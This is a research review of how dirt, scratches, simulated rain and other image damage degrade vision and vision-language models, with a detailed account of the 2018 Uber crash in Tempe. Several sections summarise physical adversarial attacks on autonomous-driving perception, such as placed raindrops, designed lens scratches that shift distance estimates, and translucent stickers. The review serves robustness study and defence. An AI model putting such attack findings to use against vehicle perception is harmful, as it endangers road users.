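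*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) compared randomly placed raindrops on a lens with deliberately placed ones, simulating the drops by blurring and distorting round areas of the image. The study used Grad-CAM to find the areas that most influenced the classifier, then searched those areas for the most damaging positions. In one comparison, randomly placed drops lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, to 97%. The most damaging arrangement lowered it by 60 points, and a less effective one by 23.

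This is a single example of each, so it doesn't indicate how often natural rain would fall in a bad arrangement. Some of the effect probably comes from simply hiding the object, because the search puts drops on its most recognisable parts. Larger drops also reduced accuracy. With 20 drops, it fell from 59% to 37% when the radius of each drop increased from 10 to 15 pixels.

The type of object made an even larger difference. With 20 of the smaller drops, the classifier still recognised 82% of parrots but only 22% of Walker hounds. Guesmi and colleagues point out that ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, many of them similar, so losing a little detail is enough to make the classifier confuse one breed with another. They propose printing the drops on a sticker, but all their results come from drops added by software.

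He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, made the comparison on a larger scale. A scratch on a lens cover spreads the light from a headlamp or a bright reflection into a streak. The researchers simulated pairs of scratches on nuScenes images and searched for angles and positions that made a vehicle seem nearer or farther away. The victims were three programs that estimate distance from a single camera image. The changes at night, as a percentage of the true distance, were:

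| Program | Random scratches, average | Designed to look nearer | Designed to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

Designed scratches had a larger effect than random ones every time, but sometimes only slightly. For MonoDepth2, random scratches caused an average error of 7.8%, compared with 8.5% for scratches designed to make the vehicle look farther away. The averages for random scratches may also understate ordinary damage because they combine positive and negative changes, which cancel. A typical random scratch could therefore shift the estimated distance by more than the average.

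Programs that detect whole vehicles and estimate their positions were less sensitive. Random scratches changed their distance estimates by at most 1.3% on average, and designed ones by at most 8.5%. He and colleagues suggest that these programs benefit from having learned the usual sizes of vehicles.

The effect also appeared with real scratched covers. In the strongest case, as a car drove towards the camera, md4all estimated its distance at about 26 metres through the scratched cover and about 20 metres through a clean one. In a night-time test with the car's lights off, the same scratches changed the average estimate by only 0.1% for md4all and 1.6% for a vehicle detector. A lens inspection in soft light could therefore miss scratches that distort distance estimates when headlights approach.

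### Attacks on detectors, distances and descriptions

The translucent patch, which Zolfi and others published in 2021, extended the lens sticker attack from classifiers to object detectors. It is also a single printed pattern that affects every frame. Attacking a detector can be more dangerous than causing a wrong label if the attack removes an object from the list the planner receives.

More recent attacks use other optical effects. He and colleagues describe a 2025 method that places a lens flare over a traffic sign so that a classifier misreads it. They also describe an extra optical element in front of the camera that shifted distance estimates by 2.7 metres in physical tests. In their own experiments, scratches shifted the estimates by about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night, but the experiments differ too much to rank the attacks fairly.

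Their scratches also help show how much an attacker has to know about the model, a question the 2019 sticker left open. Scratches designed for md4all still made MonoDepth2 estimate that vehicles were 19.1% nearer. When the researchers applied scratches designed for the distance programs to the vehicle detectors, the estimated distances hardly changed, but between 13% and 52% of the vehicles disappeared from the output. An attacker who designs scratches for the wrong model may lose control over the type of mistake but still cause a serious one.

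A second camera did not prevent the problem. He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one side of a stereo camera, which calculates distance by matching features between two images. The camera reported a solid surface about 2 metres away where the real one was 21 metres away, probably because the streak from the scratch appeared in only one image and had no true match in the other. The paper doesn't describe tuning the scratch to this camera, so accidental damage might have a similar effect, but the test covered only one scene.

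Optimised image damage can also change what a model writes about a scene. In *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added artificial rain and uneven lighting to 300 photographs and adjusted both to cause errors. They tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and related models that match images to written labels. The accuracy of four label-matching models fell from 93–98% to 35–58%, and the caption score of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, fell from 78.6 to 56.1. This attack is easier than a lens sticker because the researchers could fit the rain to each photograph separately.

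### Detecting, repairing and retraining

A faint dot is hard for a lens monitor to detect. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes an alarm for surveillance cameras that detects sudden changes in brightness and obstructions that wipe out the image's texture. On one public test set, it caught 66.7% of the faults it was designed for and 1.6% of the others. It raised no false alarms in about nine hours of video. Translucent dots leave most of the texture in place, so the alarm would probably miss them.

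Repairing the image can make matters worse. Choudhry and Das (2026), in *REVIVE*, covered 10% to 30% of street photographs with artificial marks that imitated paint, stickers and mud, then compared an object detector's results on these images with its results on the clean originals. Without repair, the detector missed 949 of 2,295 objects and reported 193 that were not in the clean results, so misses were about five times as common as invented objects. The main soiling studies did not count these two errors separately.

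The researchers then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill in the larger marks. On the 400 images where they used it, the detector missed 1,257 of 1,860 objects and reported 566 extra ones. The generator produces plausible scenery, which can hide a real car or include one that was never there. LaMa, a more conservative program for filling gaps, reduced the misses on the full set from 949 to 767.

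The best repair was to copy the hidden pixels from a clean image of the same view, which left only 72 misses. But when the copied image was two pixels out of line, the average share of objects found in each image fell from 97% to 80%. A moving car rarely has a perfectly aligned clean image to copy from. Choudhry and Das also propose a check that rejects harmful repairs. In their tests, the check compared each repair with the clean original, which a car with a dirty lens doesn't have.

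Retraining helps more against dirt than against an attacker, who can adapt to the retrained model. Uřičář et al. recovered most of the loss from simulated mud by training on muddy images. He et al. retrained md4all on images with random scratches, then searched for new scratches that would fool the retrained model. At night, the new scratches changed its distance estimates by −33.5% or +20.2%, compared with −32.4% and +23.0% before retraining.

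Flare-removal software reduced the shifts but did not eliminate them, and one program also erased real headlights. He and colleagues conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the lens and compare the camera's output with that of other sensors.

### An altered stop sign in glare and fog

A deliberate change can also coincide with bad weather. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, altering a stop sign rather than the camera. Five object detectors tried to detect the sign as a simulated car approached it at 30 miles per hour. The researchers averaged the probabilities that the detectors gave to "stop sign" and required an average of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road.

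When they changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour, the average at that distance was about 0.40, both in clear weather and in a run they describe as severe sun glare. With thick fog and a low sun, it was about 0.02 and didn't reach 0.75 until the car was 11 or 12 metres from the sign.

The glare result is doubtful because the simulator's sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, an angle that the paper elsewhere treats as night. The fog result is clearer, but none of the three runs included an unaltered sign in the same fog, so the fog alone may have caused most of the effect. In other runs, thicker fog lowered one detector's score even when nothing blocked the sign.

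In the clear-weather run, the average also changed sharply as the car moved, falling from 0.65 to 0.15 at about 32 metres, rising to 0.70 at 23 metres and falling again to 0.42 at 17 metres. At the 32-metre low point, the five detectors largely agreed, and all of them were wrong. They had all learned from the same photographs, which may be why their errors coincided. Agreement between similar programs is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

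Vassilev and colleagues saw a similar drop in a small test in which a person drove a real car towards a partly hidden stop sign at up to 10 miles per hour. The average was about 0.85 until the car was roughly 10 metres away, when it suddenly fell to 0.15. It rose back above 0.75 at about 7 metres, just before the car would have had to start braking at 6 metres.

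## Corrupted-image benchmarks: accuracy, confidence and reasoning

Corruption benchmarks measure a model's average performance on damaged images, whereas attackers look for the most harmful marks. Researchers use software to damage a standard set of test images, then compare the model's answers on the damaged images and the clean originals. Very little of this damage looks like mud, but the benchmarks cover many more models than the soiling studies do, and some also record the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

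### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, ImageNet-C. Its software applies 15 corruptions to test photographs from ImageNet:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
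| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Only frost, which the paper describes as ice crystals on a lens or window, is clearly contamination like mud or water. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test a network on unfamiliar damage. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to others.

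Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities

ResNet-50, the classifier that Li and colleagues attacked with their lens sticker, had an average corruption error of 76.7% over all 15 corruptions, apparently a solid improvement on AlexNet. It also made far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%, so a second measure subtracts each network's clean error rate before comparing them. For example, if a corruption raises AlexNet's error rate to 80% and ResNet-50's to 61.4%, the corruption error is 61.4/80, or 77%. But the corruption adds 36.5 points to AlexNet's error rate and 37.5 to ResNet-50's, so on the second measure ResNet-50 scores 37.5/36.5, or 103%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks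 and Dietterich's real results were similar, in that networks had become much more accurate but corruption still raised their error rates by about as much as before.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" introduced ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a photograph shifts, tilts or brightens slightly from frame to frame. The labels that classifiers predicted changed surprisingly often between frames that a person could hardly tell apart. A tracking program using these labels would receive several classes for a single object.

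*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) relays the criticism that ImageNet-C and similar tests give the model no prior knowledge of a corruption, even when the same one recurs many times. The tests may therefore underestimate how well a model could do if it adapted. A patch of dried mud on a lens, for example, can stay in the same place for thousands of frames. A driving system could learn to work around it, but only if its designers built in a way to adapt.

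### Confidence falls too slowly

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether a network's confidence falls as much as its accuracy when images get worse. They used networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and applied 16 corruptions from the same family, each at five severities. With every method they tried, calibration got worse as the damage increased.

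One of the methods was temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence. It divides the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax. With a temperature of 2, scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the top probability falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The ranking of the classes stays the same. Engineers choose the temperature on clean images, and it stays fixed when the images get worse. In the tests, temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly damaged images, but its calibration error rose sharply at higher severities. It still did better than no correction on both image collections.

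The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If five networks give "car" a probability of 0.95 and five give "lorry" the same, each class averages about 0.5, so disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. To check whether size alone explained the gain, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks, but this did not help at medium or high severity.

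A car would have to run all those networks on every frame. The method fails if the networks all make the same mistake, as the five stop-sign detectors did.

Good calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a program that ignored the image and always reported how common each class is would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also used scores that reward correct, confident answers, and ensembles did best on most of those too.

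### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, give some answer with near-total confidence if the input is extreme enough. A ReLU is an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

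Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number t moves the input in a straight line away from a completely black image. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate eventually leads by a growing margin. Softmax depends on the gaps between scores, so that class's probability approaches 1.

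For example, suppose the score for "car" is 0.3t + 1 and the score for "lorry" is 0.1t + 2. At t = 1 the network predicts "lorry" with a probability of 0.69. At t = 20 it predicts "car" at 0.95, and at t = 50 at 0.9999, although the input has not become more like a car. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant, only delays this, because the gap between them still grows with t. The energy score from 2020 wouldn't help in this example either, since it rates images with high raw scores as familiar.

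The proof needs two of the rates to differ, which they nearly always do. It also needs pixel values with no upper limit, but real pixels have one, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It fits mud especially poorly because dirt pulls each pixel towards the colour of the dirt, which is well within the normal range, while the proof moves inputs outside that range. The result is still a good reason not to assume that an unfamiliar image will get a low probability.

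A radial basis function network can avoid the problem because its scores depend on how close the input is to stored examples, so the probabilities even out far from all of them. Hein and colleagues instead trained an ordinary network with added images of random noise, penalising any confident answer to them. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trained on that. This greatly lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

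Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles also spread their probabilities widely on images from an unrelated collection, but did not compare the ensembles with networks trained on noise. A muddy photograph of a pedestrian is harder than noise or an unrelated image because the right answer is still one of the network's classes. The network needs to lower its confidence by the right amount, and training on noise doesn't teach it to do that.

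### How answer probabilities move in vision-language models

Newer benchmarks test models that answer questions about an image. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built BENCH-C from multiple-choice questions and tested 13 models on it, with 19 corruptions at five severities. They converted each model's scores for the answer options into probabilities so they could compare the full set before and after corruption.

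They summarise the change with a Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), which has two ingredients. The first, C, is the gap between confidence and correctness. It equals 1 minus the confidence if the answer is right, and the confidence itself if the answer is wrong. The second, S, is the spread of the probabilities. It is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if the options share it equally. With ΔC and ΔS for the changes from the clean to the corrupted image:

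RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊

Here [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term adds an extra penalty when the match gets worse and the model becomes more decisive. The last term subtracts a small amount when the match improves but the model becomes less decisive.

For example, a question has four options, and A is right. On the clean image, a model gives A a probability of 0.55, B 0.25, and C and D 0.1 each. On the blurred image, it gives B 0.8, A 0.1, and C and D 0.05 each. The quantity C rises from 0.45 to 0.8, so ΔC is 0.35. The quantity S falls from 0.82 to 0.51, so ΔS is −0.31. The score is −0.35 − 0.35 × 0.31, or about −0.46. If the model had instead kept the right answer but its confidence had fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, the score would be −0.4, although accuracy would not have changed.

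The averages over all 13 models were:

| Clean answer → corrupted answer | Share of cases | ΔS | ΔC | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.9% | +0.029 | +0.019 | −0.019 |
| Right → wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 | +0.679 | −0.709 |
| Wrong → right | 4.8% | +0.012 | −0.516 | +0.462 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 | −0.006 | −0.021 |

Accuracy fell from about 52% to 45%. Nearly 17% of answers switched between right and wrong, so the 7-point drop understates how many changed.

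The figures also put a lower limit on the confidence of the new errors. When a right answer turns wrong, ΔC is the confidence in the wrong answer minus the gap between 1 and the earlier confidence in the right answer. That gap can't be negative, so a ΔC of 0.679 means that the models' average confidence in the wrong answers was at least 0.679. S rose in these cases, so the models usually became somewhat less decisive, but not nearly enough. Sui and colleagues also found errors where the model became more decisive. They warn against treating the numbers as calibrated probabilities or comparing them between model families.

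Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate model on clean images, had the largest drop in accuracy, falling 11.5 points from 66.7%. Falcon2 fell only 4 points, but it started at 44.1% and had less room to fall. Blur did the most damage to answers that had been right. Answers that had been wrong improved as the corruption got stronger. Sui and colleagues interpret this as instability, which would be expected if heavy corruption partly shuffles the answers, since a wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right.

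None of these percentages is a typical failure rate, because the researchers kept only 849 of 4,000 questions, favouring those where corruption had changed the answers of three small models. The selection also favoured questions about maps, charts and web pages over questions about driving.

### Where the damage enters the model

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, draw on earlier studies to describe vision-language models as "fairly robust to many common corruptions", probably because their enormous training sets contain many poor images. For their own test, they picked more damaging corruptions, including noise, blur and snow, and asked the models to choose the main object in a photograph from a list. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.3% for LLaVA-NEXT and from 90.2% to 87.4% for LLaVA-1.5. InstructBLIP's accuracy barely changed, but it had started at only 70.0%.

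This conflicts with BENCH-C less than it seems to. LLaVA-NEXT's loss of 6.8 points is close to the average loss in BENCH-C, and whether that counts as robust depends on the use. Naming the main object in 87% of damaged photographs is good performance for sorting a photo album but poor for driving a car. The tasks also differ in how much detail they require. For example, a bus is still recognisable in an image too blurred for anyone to read its route number.

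Chandhok and colleagues also measured where in the model the damage took effect. An encoder first turns the image into a list of numbers, a connecting layer converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. At each stage, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the object's name from the numbers at that stage.

| LLaVA-NEXT | Clean | Corrupted |
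|---|---|---|
| After the image encoder | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| After the connecting layer | 96.6% | 88.2% |
| Written answer | 94.1% | 87.3% |

Nearly all the loss was already present in the encoder's output, and it stayed about the same size after the language model. In BLIP-2, however, the encoder's score fell by 2.8 points while the score for the written answers stayed at about 38%. This stability isn't real robustness because, as Chandhok and colleagues point out, the model's written answers had never depended much on the information that the corruption removed.

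Another of their tests, which reduced the object to a silhouette, is relevant to what a model does when dirt hides an object. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 41.7% with the original background and to 19.4% with a white one, so many of the right answers depended on the background. Uřičář and colleagues had seen similar guesswork in a network that labelled the road behind mud. Blurring only the background raised LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy by 6.7 points, so damage to an image can help if it removes distractions and leaves the object sharp.

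All these models are old by 2026 standards, and the researchers needed access to their internals, which ruled out commercial systems.

### Scientific images with parts missing

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, included some commercial models. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions about chemistry and mathematics, with images that they blurred, rotated, cropped to the centre or reduced in contrast. In a separate test, they removed more and more of the image from one side. The accuracies on ScienceQA-Chemistry, the easier of two chemistry sets, were:

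| Model | Clean | Blurred, rotated, etc. | Cut away from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7% | 73.7% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 46.9% |

InternVL2.5 lost about one point of accuracy to the ordinary corruptions, but half its accuracy when part of the image was cut out. Mathematics questions showed the same pattern, with 71.9% accuracy on clean images, 69.4% on corrupted ones and 34.4% on cut ones. A model that handles blur and contrast changes well may therefore still fail when opaque mud completely blocks part of the view. The cuts exaggerate the loss, though, because they sometimes also removed the letters beside the answer options, and mud on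 a road scene has no equivalent effect.

Several other results are strange. Claude Opus 4.7 did better when part of the image was missing than when it was complete. On the harder chemistry set, it scored 0% on clean images and 13.6% on cut ones. Rehman and Shafique got the same zero in repeated runs and do not settle on a cause, but a score that rises from zero when part of the image is removed can't be a good measure of vision. LLaVA-NeXT's identical scores on clean and corrupted images suggest that it hardly used the images. The sets also seem to be small. Most of the clean scores in the table are multiples of 1/94, which suggests a set of 94 questions. If so, InternVL2.5's loss to ordinary corruption amounts to a single question.

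The paper's worked example is more informative than its rankings. A model had to compare the acid strength of four molecules in a picture. It kept answering correctly as the picture shrank, until the largest reduction, when some of the bonds and chemical groups were missing and it switched to a wrong answer. Its response didn't mention the missing parts. It gave an orderly chain of reasoning from a misread structure, and someone who saw only the text would have had little reason to doubt it. The same problem arises when a planner receives a tidy object list from a muddy camera.

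Rehman and Shafique sorted about 26,000 errors from the cutting test into types. The largest named type, with 5,800 errors, was a breakdown in a chain of steps. They conclude that failures often come from reasoning rather than perception. The evidence for this is weak because fixed cues in the output determined each label, 5,986 errors fitted no type, and a misread bond at the first step would also make the later steps fail.

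### Errors in compressed models

Cars and robots often need a model small enough to run on board. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two such models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its numbers compressed to four bits each, and SmolVLM2-500M, which is about a fifteenth of the size. He defined three main types of error. In object blindness, the model misses a prominent object. In semantic drift, it identifies the object but gets its colour, action or another detail wrong. In prior bias, it gives an answer that fits a typical scene of that kind but not the image.

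On a set of general questions about photographs, semantic drift made up 69% of the small model's classified errors and 52% of the larger one's, while prior bias made up 4% and 20%. GPT-4o classified the errors from the text alone. All the errors came from clean images, so Erol's figures are a baseline and don't show the effect of dirt. Prior bias is the type of error one would most expect from a dirty lens, because a model that can't see part of the road can still describe what roads usually look like.

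The confidence results are more alarming because Qwen gave all 2,000 answers a confidence above 0.9, with an average of 0.999, but only 55.6% were right. This gave a calibration error of 0.443. Erol warns that the high confidence may be partly due to his method, which averaged over the words of very short answers. Whatever the cause, the scores were useless for deciding which answers to trust, because they differed too little for a rejection rule like Gogulapati's to work well.

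The small model often answered negated questions incorrectly. When Erol asked whether it was true that a visible object was *not* shown, the model wrongly agreed in 98 of 100 cases on one set of images and in all 100 on another. The larger model correctly disagreed in 49 and 86 cases, respectively. A system that used such questions to check for obstacles could wrongly conclude that there were none, even with a clean lens.

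Blur made little difference to either model. Of 100 images that both had originally got right, each model got 3 wrong when they were blurred, and an uncompressed version of Qwen got none wrong. With so few images, the true drop in accuracy could be anywhere from zero to about 7%, so the test can't show whether compression makes a model more sensitive to blur.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning repairs a bad view

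Some vision-language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This could help with a damaged image if the model used the visible parts to work out the hidden ones. But the model could also misread a detail and build a longer, more convincing argument on it, as with the molecules.

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. They used eight sets of questions and 20 types of image damage, including frost, spatter and a blank image. On corrupted images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 85.9% of its clean-image accuracy, and five reasoning versions of it kept between 83.2% and 86.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 87.8%, and its "thinking" version kept 85.6%.

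The errors also overlapped. Among questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly on clean images, both stayed right or both became wrong after corruption in 91.1% of cases. When at least one model became wrong, both did about two thirds of the time. Training a model to reason evidently does little to change which images it can read. This fits the finding that the damage occurs mainly in the image encoder, before any reasoning starts.

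It doesn't follow that reasoning is useless on bad images. The ratio shows how much of its own accuracy a model keeps, so a model that starts higher can keep a smaller share and still get more answers right. Vision-R1, one of the five reasoning versions, scored 51.8% on corrupted mathematics questions, against 40.2% for the base model. For Qwen3-VL, the benefit depended on the task:

| Question set | Base model, clean → corrupted | Thinking model, clean → corrupted |
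|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university subjects) | 56.6% → 55.4% | 70.7% → 67.0% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 79.9% → 54.0% | 86.6% → 54.3% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 92.3% → 76.1% | 88.5% → 71.0% |

The thinking model kept most of its lead over the base model on university questions. The base model's score hardly fell there either, so many of those questions probably depend more on knowledge than on fine visual detail. On charts, the thinking model's lead of almost 7 points nearly disappeared, because reasoning cannot recover a number that is no longer legible. Spotting a pedestrian through a smear seems closer to reading a damaged chart than to answering a physics question.

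The comparison has other limits. Each model got one still image and couldn't wait for the next frame, consult another sensor or ask someone to wipe the lens. Those are the most useful things a reasoning system could do about dirt. The researchers didn't measure confidence, so the comparison doesn't show whether a reasoning model is better or worse at admitting that it can't see. The models in the pairs were small, and newer flagship models had come out by late 2026. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, but not on corrupted images.

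They also tested those two on clear images that contained a distraction. An image generator added a true but irrelevant note to each of 506 images, such as a correct angle that the geometry question didn't need. Here the reasoning versions did consistently worse than their base models. Qwen2.5-VL kept 92.1% of the accuracy it had without the notes, and its reasoning versions kept 84.4% to 90.3%. GPT-5 kept 95.6%. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL mentioned the distraction in 68% of its wrong answers and 32% of its right ones. This doesn't prove that the distraction caused the errors, because a model may mention more of what is in the picture when a question is hard for it.

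A flare spot or a distorted reflection in a water drop might have a similar effect if the model took it for part of the scene. The effect would arguably be worse, since the added notes were true. These studies didn't test this, but researchers have used degraded cameras to test driving models that explain their decisions.

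## The 2018 Tempe crash: from unstable labels to a wrong predicted path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. No dirty sensor played a part. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The driving system reported no sensor failures during the trip. The crash still shows in unusual detail how perception errors, whatever their cause, can spoil a world model. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

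### How a label became a path

The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system that used one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the label determined the object's likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The system then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history).

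When a label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict their paths from their movement, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

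| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
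| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and until 1.5 seconds before impact none of the paths it predicted for Herzberg conflicted with its own. It then planned to pass her on the right. That could have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

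Someone walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second moves about 1.5 metres in the 1.1 seconds when the label kept switching. The sensor data probably contained enough movement to show that the pedestrian was crossing, but the system restarted its path prediction with each new label.

The lost history doesn't fully explain the error. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had been stable long enough for the system to use some history, yet it still predicted movement along the lane. A steady but wrong label might have produced the same wrong path throughout. The NTSB cites the wrong labels, the discarded history, and a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

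Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking in time to avoid her. But this version also included other changes and labelled her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped by itself.

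### Why the car braked too late

The system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to then hold back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently on a clear road. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

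After that second, the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. The design didn't allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The wrong path prediction probably mattered more than the delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. By a rough calculation, immediate braking within the system's limits would only have reduced the impact speed to a little over 30 mph, because those limits made the braking force build up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. A correct prediction a few seconds earlier would have left enough room to stop.

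The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. She had been streaming a video on her phone, and about 6 seconds before impact she looked down for 5 seconds. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

The Board also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The Board also listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

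Uber had also removed two safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's system didn't depend on Uber's world model, much like the separate emergency brake that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

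### How tracking can make a smudge look real

The Tempe system discarded too much tracking history. The opposite failure occurs when a tracking program counts each repetition of the same error as new evidence. A smudge on a lens can cause this because it appears in every frame.

The usual way of adding up such evidence is common in robot mapping. An occupancy grid divides a robot's surroundings into cells and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) credits the simple update rule for these grids to work by Moravec in 1988, and points out that it treats all cells and observations as independent. A tracker can use the same rule to decide whether an object exists:

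new odds = old odds × (probability of this image if the object exists ÷ probability if it doesn't)

Suppose a smudge looks slightly like a vehicle, so each frame favours a vehicle by 1.5 to 1. Before the first frame, the odds of a vehicle in that spot are 1 to 1,000. After n frames, they are 1.5ⁿ to 1,000:

| Frames | Odds that the vehicle exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
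| 10 | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 30 | 192 | 99.5% |

At 30 frames per second, the tracker's estimated probability of a vehicle would reach 99.5% in one second, although all the evidence came from a single smudge. The planner would then receive a vehicle that isn't there. If the tracker counted the smudge only once, the odds would be 1.5 to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.15%. Later experiments measured how badly such phantom objects affected a simulated car.

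*Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* describes a similar problem with sonar. Some sound pulses didn't return directly to the robot, so the program treated them as evidence of free space, and several walls disappeared from the map. Laser mapping suffers less because its many accurate measurements quickly outweigh the bad assumption. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) warns that treating cells as independent produces conflicting maps with noisy sensors such as stereo cameras. A smudge can affect many neighbouring cells across many frames, so neither the cells nor the frames can be treated as independent.

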